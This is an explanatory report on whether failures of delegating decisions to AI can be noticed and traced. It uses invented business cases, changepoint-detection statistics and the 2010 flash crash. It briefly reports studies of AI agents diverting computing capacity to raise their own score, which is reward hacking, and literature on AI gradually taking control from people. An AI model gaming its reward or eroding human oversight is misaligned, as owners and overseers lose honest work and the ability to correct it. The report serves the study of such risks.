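# How visible failures of AI delegation are, compared with flash crashes and software outages

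## Why it matters whether AI delegation failures can be seen

Delegating to AI means letting an automated system make or carry out decisions that a person would otherwise make. In some industries, software routinely recommends products, trades shares and plans deliveries. Newer systems that can read and write everyday language can do work that until recently needed office staff, such as answering complaints, choosing suppliers or screening job applicants. Companies, public bodies and armed forces delegate for much the same reasons, because the machine costs less or works faster, and sometimes because it makes fewer mistakes.

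People can delegate a decision and still keep control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might destroy civilisation or take it out of human hands, notes that people routinely delegate while keeping the means to change the goals, the rules and who holds authority. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on the worry that AI will slowly displace people, goes further and suggests that an AI system whose aims match those of the people it serves might decide better than they would, in which case refusing to delegate could be a mistake.

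The problem is over-delegation, which means delegating more than the delegator would choose if it knew all the consequences. For example, a hospital might let software book its appointments and learn a year later that the software has been putting the sickest patients at the back of the queue. If the hospital would have kept a clerk on the job had it known, it over-delegated. Because over-delegation depends on the delegator not knowing the consequences, it matters a lot whether anyone can see the failure.

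### How rivalry spreads delegation

Suppose ten firms sell similar insurance, and one lets an AI system set prices and settle claims. That firm now answers in seconds instead of days and employs fewer people, so it can charge less. Customers move to it, and the other nine can copy it, find some other advantage or shrink. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this pressure to extend well beyond routine tasks to investment and supply decisions, and to put firms that insist on strict human oversight at a serious disadvantage. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), companies and others will cede control because "they cannot afford not to". Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, applies the same reasoning to political parties, arguing that those that use AI well will win elections over those that lag behind.

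Oversight tends to decline as delegation continues. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. At first, staff check the system's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Staff also give vaguer instructions. They once described each advertisement in detail, but now they ask for a new campaign modelled on past successes. To carry it out, the system gets access to bank accounts or the power to hire and fire.

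The managers in that story can't tell whether a year without corrections means that the system made no serious mistakes or that nobody noticed them. Cutting the checks is sensible if there were no serious mistakes. But if mistakes went unnoticed, each month without corrections makes the company more confident about delegating further and less likely to find out that it shouldn't.

Selection is the process by which practices spread or shrink across a market because the companies that use them grow, fail or are imitated. The idea comes from biology, but Hendrycks argues that it applies to any systems that vary and compete. The ten insurers differ in how much they delegate, mostly keep the same practices from year to year, and grow at different rates. That is enough for a practice to spread without anyone planning it.

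### The proposed check

Selection could also work against over-delegation. If delegating too much led to expensive failures, the firms that did it would lose ground and the rest would hold back. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that expects AI to develop much as earlier technologies have, argues that firms will always be tempted to let AI systems carry out large tasks from end to end. But doing so makes the work harder to follow and control, and the essay expects the resulting risks to "act as a natural check against ceding too much control" because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable. It also calls for regulation to reinforce this market pressure. The essay does not cover military AI, so it offers no similar reassurance about rival armed forces.

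The check can work by loss or by learning, and the two have different requirements. With loss, a firm whose system makes bad decisions earns less than its rivals and shrinks, even if nobody there finds out why. This only happens if the harm reaches the firm's own results and hurts that firm more than its rivals. If all ten insurers in a market buy the same faulty system, they all suffer alike and no firm gains an advantage from caution.

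Learning can work faster, since one firm's failure may warn the others. But rivals, customers and regulators can learn only from the evidence that reaches them, so the failure has to be legible, meaning that they can notice it, date it and trace it to a cause.

Even a fully visible failure will not restrain a firm if somebody else bears the loss. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models identical competing firms in a market where replacing workers with AI reduces spending across the whole market. With N firms, each bears only 1/N of the spending loss it causes, so each automates more than the firms would choose if they decided together. This happens even when every firm foresees exactly what its rivals will do.

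Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies a related case in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) divert part of a firm's computing capacity to work that raises their score but earns the owner nothing. Prices limit this to a degree, because the remaining useful work becomes more valuable as more capacity is diverted. But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm at once. Such a loss reduces the return on useful work more than it reduces the score, so prices become less effective at limiting diversion. The owners in Pinter's model know what their agents are rewarded for. Neither model depends on ignorance, so neither describes over-delegation in the sense used here, and making failures easier to see would not by itself solve the problem in either.

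### One company, two failures

When the delegator does bear the loss, much depends on the form the failure takes. Imagine a company that sells kitchen equipment online. The figures below are invented.

One morning a supplier changes the layout of its price list, and a company's automated ordering system starts reading the wrong column. At 9:10 it orders 40,000 kettles instead of 400. By 9:30 the bank has blocked a payment and the supplier has called. Staff switch the system off at 10:10. After returns, the error costs the company $220,000. A manager can explain on one page when the failure began, what caused it, what it cost and what the company will do differently. The supplier mentions it to other customers, and some of them check their own ordering software that week.

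The same company lets another system decide on the 1,000 refund requests it receives each month. At first the system wrongly refuses 20 of them, about as many as the clerks did. Then the company changes its product range and new kinds of customer arrive, but the system keeps applying patterns it learned from the first year's cases. Every month it wrongly refuses two more requests than the month before, so after five years it wrongly refuses 140 a month.

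No month in those five years stands out. Chance alone would move a monthly count of 20 up or down by four or five, so a rise of two would go unnoticed even if somebody were counting. Over a whole year the rise would come to 24, and a manager who counted would see it. Nobody counts, because the only way to learn that a refusal was wrong is to have a careful person review the case again, and the company bought the system to avoid paying that person. The company tracks reply time, cost per case and refund spending. All three look healthy, and refund spending falls because of the fault. Some customers complain, but refused customers always did. Others buy their next saucepan elsewhere, and management blames the weak sales on a new competitor.

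Over the five years, the system wrongly refuses 3,660 more requests than it would have at its original error rate. If each one costs the company $60 in lost purchases, the total is $219,600, almost exactly the price of the kettles. The company has learned something from the kettle loss but nothing from the wrongful refusals.

### Loud failures, silent failures and drift

The kettle order is a loud failure, meaning one that produces an error message, a halt, a loss or a complaint that people recognise as a sign of trouble. The refund system is a silent failure, meaning one during which every signal the company monitors looks normal. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends as much on the monitoring as on the fault. If the company had paid someone to recheck 100 randomly chosen refund decisions every year, the sample at the end of the second year would have contained about seven wrong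 decisions, up from two at the start, and the company would have found the fault three years sooner.

The refund case is also an example of drift, in which a system's results move gradually away from what people want, with no single moment of breakdown. Drift is often silent, but people can notice it if the quantity that is changing is monitored. Silent failures can also be sudden, as when a botched update ruins a system's decisions overnight without affecting any monitored signal.

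People discussing AI failures often conflate three further properties, because the familiar disasters have at least two of them. A failure is sudden if the harm arrives within a short time, visible if people in a position to act can notice it without a special search, and attributable if someone can establish which system, decision or party caused it. The 2010 flash crash, when US share prices plunged within minutes, is an easy example of automation failure to recall, and it encourages people to think that serious failures will also be quick and obvious. The invented cases below show how a failure can have some of these properties without the others.

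| Failure | Sudden? | Visible? | Attributable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's card payments stop, and the screen shows an error from one supplier's software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A market price collapses while hundreds of firms' programs trade with one another | Yes | Yes | Perhaps never |
| An overnight update makes a lender's system reject most applicants over 70 | Yes | No | Yes, once someone reads the update record |
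| A parcel sorter misreads slightly more labels each month, and a counter logs every misread | No | Yes | Yes |
| Queues at a public office lengthen for years after it automates, while its budget also falls | No | Yes | No |
| An assistant used by millions slowly narrows the options that its users consider | No | No | No |

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post on when a smaller AI disaster would move governments to act against a greater one, separates the properties in a similar way. It argues that the event must make an impression, happen over a short time, appear to people to be caused by AI, and meet several other conditions, such as being unexpected. The post gives a pandemic as its example of an event that people might not attribute to AI. Everyone noticed COVID-19, yet its origin remains in dispute, and a germ that someone designed with AI help might show no sign of AI's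 role. The post counts an event as attributed to AI if the public believes AI caused it, even if the public is wrong. People could therefore draw a firm but mistaken lesson from a visible failure.

### Two expectations

Some people expect visible failures to teach caution. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that organisations try out a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones, so a system that lacks common sense will fail early, where the stakes are low. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two cases in which people learned from failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers worked out what had gone wrong and changed their methods, and exhaustive investigation of air crashes has helped make fatal ones very rare. In both cases, people understood the machine well enough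 to find the fault. The page contrasts these cases with AI behaviour that nobody predicted.

Some researchers expect the opposite, that harm will build up without a signal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control slipping away through small decisions that each seem sensible because they save time or money. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that no single AI system has to behave badly for this to happen, and that responsibility spreads over so many parties that it becomes hard to hold any of them to account. Competition may not help either, because teams of people and AI could beat people working alone by being more efficient, even where their output departs from human values (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to whole societies.

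Even a highly visible AI failure may not persuade people to be more careful. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) disputes the hope that smaller AI disasters will by themselves make people more cautious. A reader's comment on the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who holds that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug with an easy fix.

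Both sides can accept that a firm will react to a loss that it can see, trace and has to pay for. They disagree about how much of the harm from over-delegation is of this kind, and how far delegation will have gone before anyone finds the other harms. The answer may well differ between kinds of decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is confident in this check on over-delegation, but it acknowledges that tracing harm to a product is fairly easy in transport and extremely hard in social media. It says some future uses of AI are likely to resemble transport and others social media.

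## What makes an automation failure visible and traceable

A plane crash teaches the airline industry something, while a decade of slightly worse recommendations may teach nobody anything. The difference arises in the steps that connect a harm to a change in somebody's behaviour. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps AI risks as step-by-step pathways from a hazard to a harm, so that people can see where to intervene. The same method works for what happens once the harm has begun. The pathway from a failure to a lesson has six links:

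1. The harm starts.
2. It changes something that somebody measures.
3. The change stands out from ordinary variation.
4. Somebody ties the change to a cause.
5. People outside the organisation hear of it.
6. Those people can act on what they hear.

If any one link breaks, outsiders learn nothing from the failure. Suppose that each of the five links after the first held in four cases out of five, independently of the others. Outsiders would then learn from only about a third of failures. In practice the links are not independent. An abrupt failure is easier to notice, easier to date and harder to hide, so all the links tend to hold, whereas a slow failure tends to break several at once. The failures that people remember are therefore an unrepresentative sample of those that occur.

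### A measure that already exists

People keep long records of some quantities for reasons other than detecting automation failures. Companies count money and stock, hospitals count deaths, and a supplier knows how many kettles a customer usually orders. An automation failure that disturbs one of these quantities leaves a trace even if nobody was looking for it, unlike the wrongly refused refunds in the earlier example.

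The record also has to cover a period before the failure. If the refund system had wrongly refused 60 requests a month from its first day, its own records would show a steady 60. The fault would be visible only by comparison with the clerks' old error rate of 20 a month, and few companies measure how often their staff make mistakes before replacing them.

Averaging can hide a harm that a record contains. If complaints at one of a company's 50 equal-sized branches jump by five times that branch's usual weekly variation, a manager who looks at that branch will see the jump immediately. In the company-wide total, the same jump is only about 0.7 times the total's usual weekly variation, and the best statistical test would need about 18 weeks to detect it.

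### Telling a change from noise

Changepoint detection is the statistical task of spotting a real change in a noisy series. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, quotes a definition from a popular book he co-wrote: "the determination that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations."

A hypothetical company receives an average of 400 complaints a week, with a standard deviation, s, of 20, so about two weeks in three bring between 380 and 420. One week, the AI system that answers its customers develops a fault, and the average is higher by d from then on.

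The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever a week's complaint count passes a fixed line. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a technical review, credits this method to Shewhart and notes that it remains widely used because it is simple. If the company draws its line at 462 complaints, chance alone will trigger an alarm about once in 1,000 weeks. A fault that adds 100 complaints a week will almost certainly cross the line in the first week. A fault that adds 20 will take about 55 weeks on average to trigger the alarm, and one that adds 2 will take more than 700.

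That rule wastes information because it uses only the current week's count. Page's cumulative sum (CUSUM) test also uses the counts from past weeks. The manager first chooses a size of rise to look for, say 20 complaints. Each week she subtracts 410 (the ordinary level plus half the rise) from the new count and adds the result to a running total, which she resets to zero if it falls below zero. With counts of 405, 422, 431 and 398, the total goes 0, 12, 33, 21. In ordinary weeks she adds minus 10 on average, which keeps the total close to zero. After a rise of 20 she adds plus 10 on average, so the total climbs until it passes the alarm threshold.

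The test compares two explanations of each week's count, one in which the average is still 400 and one in which it has risen by d. To measure how strongly a week's count supports the second explanation, the test divides the count's probability under the second by its probability under the first and takes the logarithm. If the noise follows a bell curve, this logarithm averages d²/(2s²) per week after the shift. That average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much evidence one week supplies on average.

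How much evidence the manager should demand depends on how many false alarms she can tolerate. Let G be the average number of observations between false alarms when nothing is wrong, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the average run length to false alarm. If she waits until the data favour a change by G to one, false alarms will come no more often than once in G observations on average. On the logarithmic scale, G to one is ln(G), where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing the evidence she needs by the evidence each week supplies gives the delay:

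delay ≈ 2s² ln(G) / d²

The delay is the average number of observations between the shift and the alarm. Lorden proved in 1971 that, once G is very large, Page's test attains this delay and no other test can shorten it by any meaningful proportion. His standard is strict because it assumes the worst possible starting date for the shift and the least helpful data beforehand. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) report in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* that Moustakides later proved Page's test exactly optimal by the same standard.

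The delay depends far more on the size of the shift than on the tolerance for false alarms. Halving the shift, d, makes the delay four times as long. Raising G from a thousand to a million makes false alarms a thousand times rarer but only doubles the delay.

### Where the rough formula fails

With weekly data and G = 1,000, ln(G) is about 6.9. A shift of 5s, or 100 extra complaints a week, has a delay of about half a week, so it shows in the first week's count. A shift of 0.1s, or two extra complaints a week, has a delay of about 1,380 weeks, or 26 years.

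The second figure cannot be right. A manager who ignored the data and raised an alarm at random, with a one in 1,000 chance each week, would take 1,000 weeks on average, and the best test can't be slower than that. The formula holds when G is much larger than the delay, but it greatly overstates the delay when the two are close.

Chronopoulou and Fellouris (2011), in *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes*, derive expressions that remain exact when G is small, for an idealised, continuously observed series. If t is 2s²/d² and b is the alarm threshold, the average time between false alarms is t(eᵇ − b − 1) and the average delay is t(e⁻ᵇ + b − 1). For a shift of 0.1s, t is 200 weeks, so setting the time between false alarms to 1,000 weeks gives b ≈ 2.09 and a delay of about 243 weeks, a little under five years. Weekly data behave much like the continuous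 case when the shift is small.

| Extra complaints a week | Size of shift | Rough formula | Closer formula | Extra complaints before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5s | Under 1 week | First week | About 100 |
| 20 | 1s | 14 weeks | 10 weeks | About 210 |
| 10 | 0.5s | 55 weeks | 31 weeks | About 310 |
| 4 | 0.2s | 345 weeks | 111 weeks | About 450 |
| 2 | 0.1s | 1,380 weeks | 243 weeks | About 490 |

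The last column shows that a small fault can do more damage than a big one before anyone notices it. By the time the alarm goes off, the fault that adds two complaints a week has produced nearly five times as many complaints as the fault that adds a hundred.

Delays of decades are still realistic for a company that monitors many things. If it tracks 200 measures and wants only one false alarm per 1,000 weeks across all of them, each measure needs G = 200,000. Even by the closer formula, a shift of 0.1s in one of them would then take about 1,180 weeks, or 23 years, to find. Most companies also use less effective monitoring than this. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that a CUSUM test works best only for the size of shift its user chose in advance. A test set up for a shift of 1s would need about 440 weeks to find one of 0.1s, and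 a test set up for 0.1s would take about 21 weeks, instead of 10, to find a shift of 1s.

All these figures also assume that the ordinary level and its variation are known and stable, that each week's noise is independent of the last, and that the noise follows a bell curve. Real complaint counts vary with the seasons, and one bad news story can raise them for several weeks in a row. Both make it harder to tell a fault from noise, so a real company should expect longer delays than the table shows, or more false alarms. The calculation also ends at the alarm, but the full detection delay lasts until someone able to act recognises the failure, so it includes any time the alarm waits in an inbox. Chronopoulou and Fellouris point out that a CUSUM test is practically certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and a manager who has investigated two or three of those may be slow to look into the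 next.

### Slow slides

Drift behaves differently from a sudden shift, because the gap between the present and the past keeps growing. Suppose a measure worsens by c every week. After i weeks it has moved by ci, so that week supplies evidence of (ci)²/(2s²). Liang and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the delay for a changing series is about the time that the accumulated evidence takes to reach ln(G). Adding up the evidence over n weeks gives roughly c²n³/(6s²). Setting this equal to ln(G) and solving for n gives:

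delay ≈ (6s² ln(G) / c²)^(1/3)

For c = 0.01s and G = 1,000, the delay is about 75 weeks. In the complaints example, this drift adds one extra weekly complaint every five weeks. When the alarm sounds, the company is receiving about 15 more complaints a week than it used to, still less than one standard deviation above normal, and has already received some 560 extra complaints. This formula is also rough and probably overestimates the delay, for the same reason as the one for sudden shifts.

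A slide ten times slower takes about 346 weeks, or nearly seven years, to detect. That is less than five times as long as the faster slide takes, but about 1,200 extra complaints accumulate by then, twice as many as for the faster slide. Slower faults, like smaller ones, do more harm before they are detected.

The refund system shows how much of the cost a company could avoid by measuring. Its wrongful refusals rose by two a month, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If someone had rechecked every refusal and applied the best test, allowing one false alarm per 1,000 months, the formula gives an alarm after about six months. By then the fault would have caused 42 extra wrongful refusals and cost $2,520, compared with $219,600 over five years. If someone had rechecked a random tenth of all decisions each month, the alarm would have come after about 13 months and the fault would have cost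 roughly $11,000. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates because the bell curve fits such small counts poorly, but they suggest that a modest amount of checking would prevent most of the loss.

### Baselines that move with the slide

These calculations compare each new observation with a fixed past baseline. Many dashboards reasonably compare it with the recent past instead, because businesses grow and seasons change, but this can hide the harm from a slow decline indefinitely.

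If the manager compares each week with the average of the previous four, the slide of 0.2 complaints a week produces an expected gap of only half a complaint, because those four weeks lie on average two and a half weeks in the past (2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5). The gap is the same in the tenth year as in the first, because the baseline rises as fast as the weekly count. The ordinary variation in such a comparison is about 22 complaints. If she sets her alarm so that chance triggers it once in 1,000 weeks, the slide raises the chance of an alarm in any given week only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.08 in 1,000.

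The manager would wait around 930 weeks, nearly 18 years, for an alarm. By then the company would receive about 586 complaints in an ordinary week instead of 400. The alarm would mark one unusually bad week, and the next week would look fine compared with the month before. Adding up the weekly gaps would eventually reveal the rise in complaints, but she checks each gap and then discards it.

Keeping a fixed baseline also causes problems. A company that doubles its sales should expect more complaints, and a manager who gets an alarm for that reason will want to reset the baseline. Dividing complaints by orders solves this problem, but others, such as a change in the mix of customers, are harder to solve. Every reset also discards any evidence of a decline that has built up so far.

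### Harm that no measure records

The formulas also show that data can't reveal a failure if the harmed quantity has no effect on anything people measure. *Quickest Change Detection* notes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when the data have the same distribution before and after the change. In that case each week supplies no evidence, and ln(G) divided by zero has no finite value. An alarm will still sound eventually, but only by chance, at the same rate as if nothing had gone wrong. Neither better statistics nor more years of the same data can help.

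Partial measurement is more common than none. Organisations often track a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, such as reply time for good service. If only a tenth of the harm shows up in the proxy, the shift is a tenth of the size and, by the rough formula, the delay is a hundred times as long. A proxy can also move the wrong way, as refund spending did. Software has a related problem called gray failure, in which a fault affects users while the system's own health checks still pass.

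A harm can also fade from the data without ending. If customers whom a company treats badly complain at first and then leave, complaints rise, then drift back towards normal as the people most likely to complain disappear. Liang and colleagues show that detection works if the evidence from each new observation shrinks slowly enough. It breaks down if that evidence is inversely proportional to the time since the change, because the total then grows only as the logarithm of time. In a measure with constant noise, this happens when the visible shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the elapsed time. After 100 weeks the shift would be a tenth of its original size, and waiting longer would hardly help.

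### From a change to its cause

An alarm shows that something has changed, and roughly when. Attribution needs other evidence.

Knowing when a failure began helps most when it began abruptly. An analyst using Page's test can estimate the start of a change as the last week when the running total stood at zero. The error in this estimate grows roughly in proportion to s²/d², so a shift of 5s can be dated to the week, while the error for a shift of 0.1s may be on the order of 100 weeks. Suppose the company makes ten changes a week to its software, prices and procedures. If it keeps time-stamped records of them, it has about ten possible causes to check for the large shift and a thousand or more for the small one. Without records, it has to rely on people's memories. A gradual decline may match no entry in the records, as when the refund system stayed the same and the customers changed.

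Even a precise date can leave several possible explanations. Suppose one of the ten insurers hands its claims to an AI system in January, and by June its disputed claims have risen from 50 per 1,000 to 62. But the insurer also rewrote its policies in March, and a storm in April brought in unusual claims. Its own figures are consistent with all three explanations.

The other nine insurers kept their clerks, and over the same months their disputes rose from 50 to 58. If the storm affected all ten insurers alike, it accounts for eight of the first insurer's twelve extra disputes. Something particular to that insurer caused the other four, and it could still be the new policy wording. To test this, the insurer could send a random one in twenty claims to clerks who apply the same wording. If a smaller share of the clerks' claims is disputed, the AI system is the likely cause.

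Now suppose all ten insurers delegate in January because none wants to fall behind. Disputes rise from 50 to 62 at every insurer. Nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from the storm and how much from the AI systems, because there is no insurer that didn't delegate to compare against. The rise of 12 is three times the earlier gap of four, so it is easier to see, but its cause is much harder to identify.

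This can happen even if rivals don't move on the same day. Suppose the first insurer's disputes rise by 0.5s relative to the others. Comparing that insurer with the average of the other nine takes about 34 weeks to produce an alarm, again with one false alarm per 1,000 weeks. If the other nine copy the system within six months, the comparison group disappears before enough evidence has accumulated. Competitive pressure of the sort that Kulveit and colleagues expect would therefore spread a practice while removing the best means of judging it. Some comparisons might remain possible, for example with insurers in another country or with cases that a firm deliberately keeps in human hands, but firms under pressure to cut costs have little reason to pay for keeping those cases.

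A failure is also easier to trace when one system caused it. Chin distinguishes harms that a single AI agent causes from harms that arise when several interact, which nobody can trace to any one agent. He also draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complex, tightly connected system combine to produce a disaster, even though each part seems to work as intended. A complete log of every component may then contain no errors.

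A gradual loss of control can also be hard to date. Chin uses the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for such a loss because, although the crash was sudden, the shift to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. Investigators can date the collapse of prices to the minute, but they have no date for when the market came to depend on the programs.

### Reaching people who can act

Even after an organisation has noticed and explained a harm, its staff may fix the fault quietly, because admitting to it could bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Rivals running the same system then learn nothing from it. Outsiders hear of a failure mainly when they run into it themselves, when the people it harmed complain, or when a law or contract requires the organisation to disclose it. The kettle supplier, for example, knew about the faulty order as soon as it arrived, so the company could not have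 hidden it from them.

Complaints reveal fewer failures than one might expect, because people have to know that a decision went against them, suspect that it was wrong and have somewhere to complain. A job applicant whom a faulty system screens out gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, so she may not suspect an error. Even if she complains, the pattern emerges only when somebody collects thousands of such cases.

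A fault takes longer to detect when few of the people it harms complain. Suppose a fault harms an extra 40 people a week. If all of them complained, the best test would raise an alarm in about three weeks. If only one in twenty did, there would be two extra complaints a week, and the test would take 243 weeks. A duty to disclose prevents this loss of evidence, but only for harms that the organisation has itself detected.

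Finally, whoever hears of the failure needs the power to respond and a workable alternative. A customer can switch insurers only if some insurer still works differently. A regulator may have the authority to halt a system, but hesitate if the clerks who used to do the work left years ago and nobody remembers the procedure. Long detection delays make this worse, because the organisation keeps losing staff and skills in the meantime. Some faults are discovered only when going back would cost more than living with them.

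### A checklist for judging a failure

The questions below cover the steps from the start of a harm to the response. A bad answer to any one of them may be enough to prevent a response, so adding up the good answers would be misleading.

| Question | The failure is easier to learn from if | The lesson may be lost if |
|---|---|---|
| How did the harm begin? | It began within hours or days | It built up over years, or was there from the system's first day |
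| Did anyone already measure what was harmed? | A record existed for other reasons | People tracked only a proxy, or an average that diluted the harm |
| How large was the change? | It was several times the ordinary variation | It was a small fraction of the ordinary variation |
| What did people compare it with? | A fixed period before the change | The previous week or month |
| Was anyone unaffected? | Some rivals, regions or randomly chosen cases did not use the system | Everyone delegated at about the same time |
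| How many causes were possible? | One system was responsible, and time-stamped records show what changed | Several systems interacted, or other things changed too |
| Could the harmed people tell? | They knew what had happened and where to complain | Each saw only an ordinary-looking decision |
| Did anyone have to disclose it? | A law, contract or outside party made it public | Only the organisation knew, and it could stay silent |
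| Who could respond? | Someone had the authority to stop the system and another way to do the work | The staff, skills or alternatives had gone |

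## Flash crashes and trading errors

Automation failures should be easiest to catch in trading, because markets publish the price of every trade and record who made it. Even so, people still disagree about what caused the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within half an hour. By contrast, when a software error cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in August 2012, investigators traced it to a single computer that a technician had missed during an update.

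### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account of the flash crash, by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of its summary.

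Markets were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. Many investors bet on US shares as a whole, or protect themselves against a fall, with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies. One contract was worth about $50,000. By 2:30 pm, waiting orders to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, so a large seller would find fewer buyers than usual.

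At 2:32 on 6 May a fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale at least this large once in the previous year, using manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes.

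The 9% rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the program sells 900 in the next. If the firms that bought those contracts trade them among themselves until volume reaches 50,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the following minute, even though no new buyers have arrived.

According to the staffs' rough account, the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long, and other middlemen. The high-frequency traders accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then the orders waiting to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level,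 and the E-mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the plunge.

Some individual shares fared worse. Many firms that normally buy and sell shares continuously had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, and many of them stopped at about the same time. In some shares, the only offers left were placeholder quotes, which firms post to meet a duty to quote and never expect anyone to accept. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices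 at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Smaller discounts did not qualify, so people who had sold at half price, for example, bore the loss.

### Why everyone saw it

The flash crash was easy to notice because thousands of people were watching prices when the Dow Jones index, which tracks 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points. The rebound helped show that the low prices were almost certainly wrong, since no news explained either the fall or the recovery. If prices had stayed low, many people might have concluded that investors were worried about Greece.

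Even so, the crash was visible only to people who checked prices often enough. Aldrich and colleagues point out that someone who compared the day's opening and closing prices would have had no idea anything unusual had happened. The main indices closed about 3% down, a large fall but not an extraordinary one.

Regulators had better evidence than the public. All trading in the E-mini takes place on one exchange, the CME, which gives the CFTC an audit trail showing each trade's buyer and seller accounts, price, quantity, time to the nearest second, and whose order was already waiting. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used this record in *The Flash Crash* to study all of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the main E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May. Few automation failures outside finance leave evidence this complete.

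### Ten years of argument over the cause

Establishing what caused the crash took far longer than noticing it.

| Time after the crash began | What happened |
|---|---|
| Minutes | The CME's safeguard paused E-mini trading |
| Hours | Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades |
| 8 days | The press named the large seller |
| 12 days | Regulators' staffs published a preliminary report |
| 5 weeks | The SEC approved trading pauses for large companies' shares |
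| 21 weeks | The staffs published their explanation |
| Almost 5 years | US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao |
| Almost 10 years | A judge sentenced Sarao, and people still disputed his part in the crash |

According to Compliance Week, a trade publication, the staffs had found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism by the time of their preliminary report, and were still working on six main hypotheses and findings. Fortune's *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm* (2010) identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund company, which said it had only been hedging against a decline.

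The staffs' final explanation combined a nervous market with Waddell & Reed's sale, and their figures give it some support. Between 2:32 and 2:45, sellers who were reducing their holdings, rather than trading back and forth, sold more than 80,000 contracts. The corresponding buyers bought only about 50,000, leaving a gap of 30,000. Waddell & Reed's program sold about 35,000 contracts in those minutes, more than the whole gap. But other traders might have behaved differently without the program, so these figures cannot show that the crash would not have happened.

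Many people suspected the high-frequency traders instead. Kirilenko and colleagues identified these traders as the 16 most active accounts among those that traded all day while holding little. They measured how the accounts' holdings changed, second by second, as prices moved from 3 to 5 May. They then tested whether this relationship was different during the crash and found no difference for the high-frequency traders.

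This finding doesn't clear the high-frequency traders of blame. A strategy that is harmless in normal trading can make things worse when buyers are scarce. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000, and shortly before the pause they sold heavily as prices dropped further. The researchers say explicitly that their comparison does not establish cause and effect. If they are right about the trading pattern, though, a high-frequency firm that checked its own program for odd behaviour on 6 May might have found none.

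Nanex, a market data company, defended Waddell & Reed's program. The fund company gave Nanex its trading records, and aiCIO, a publication for institutional investors, reported the results in October 2010. Nanex called the program "very well behaved", said that it stopped when prices fell sharply, and blamed the firms that had bought the contracts and dumped them. It also found that most of the program's selling came after the crash. The staffs' figures support this, since the program still had about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts to sell when the pause came. But the 35,000 sold earlier could still have started the fall. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, told aiCIO that the sale was the first domino to go. In his official statement, *Crash Cart* (2010), he had also said that there was "no one culprit".

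Even basic facts about the program are in dispute. Flood, in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade*, reported that Waddell & Reed's broker, Barclays Capital, had executed the sale, and that the program may have taken price into account more than the regulators thought. Kirilenko and colleagues note that, according to Nanex, the seller never placed an order designed to trade immediately. But the finance researchers Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which are designed to do so.

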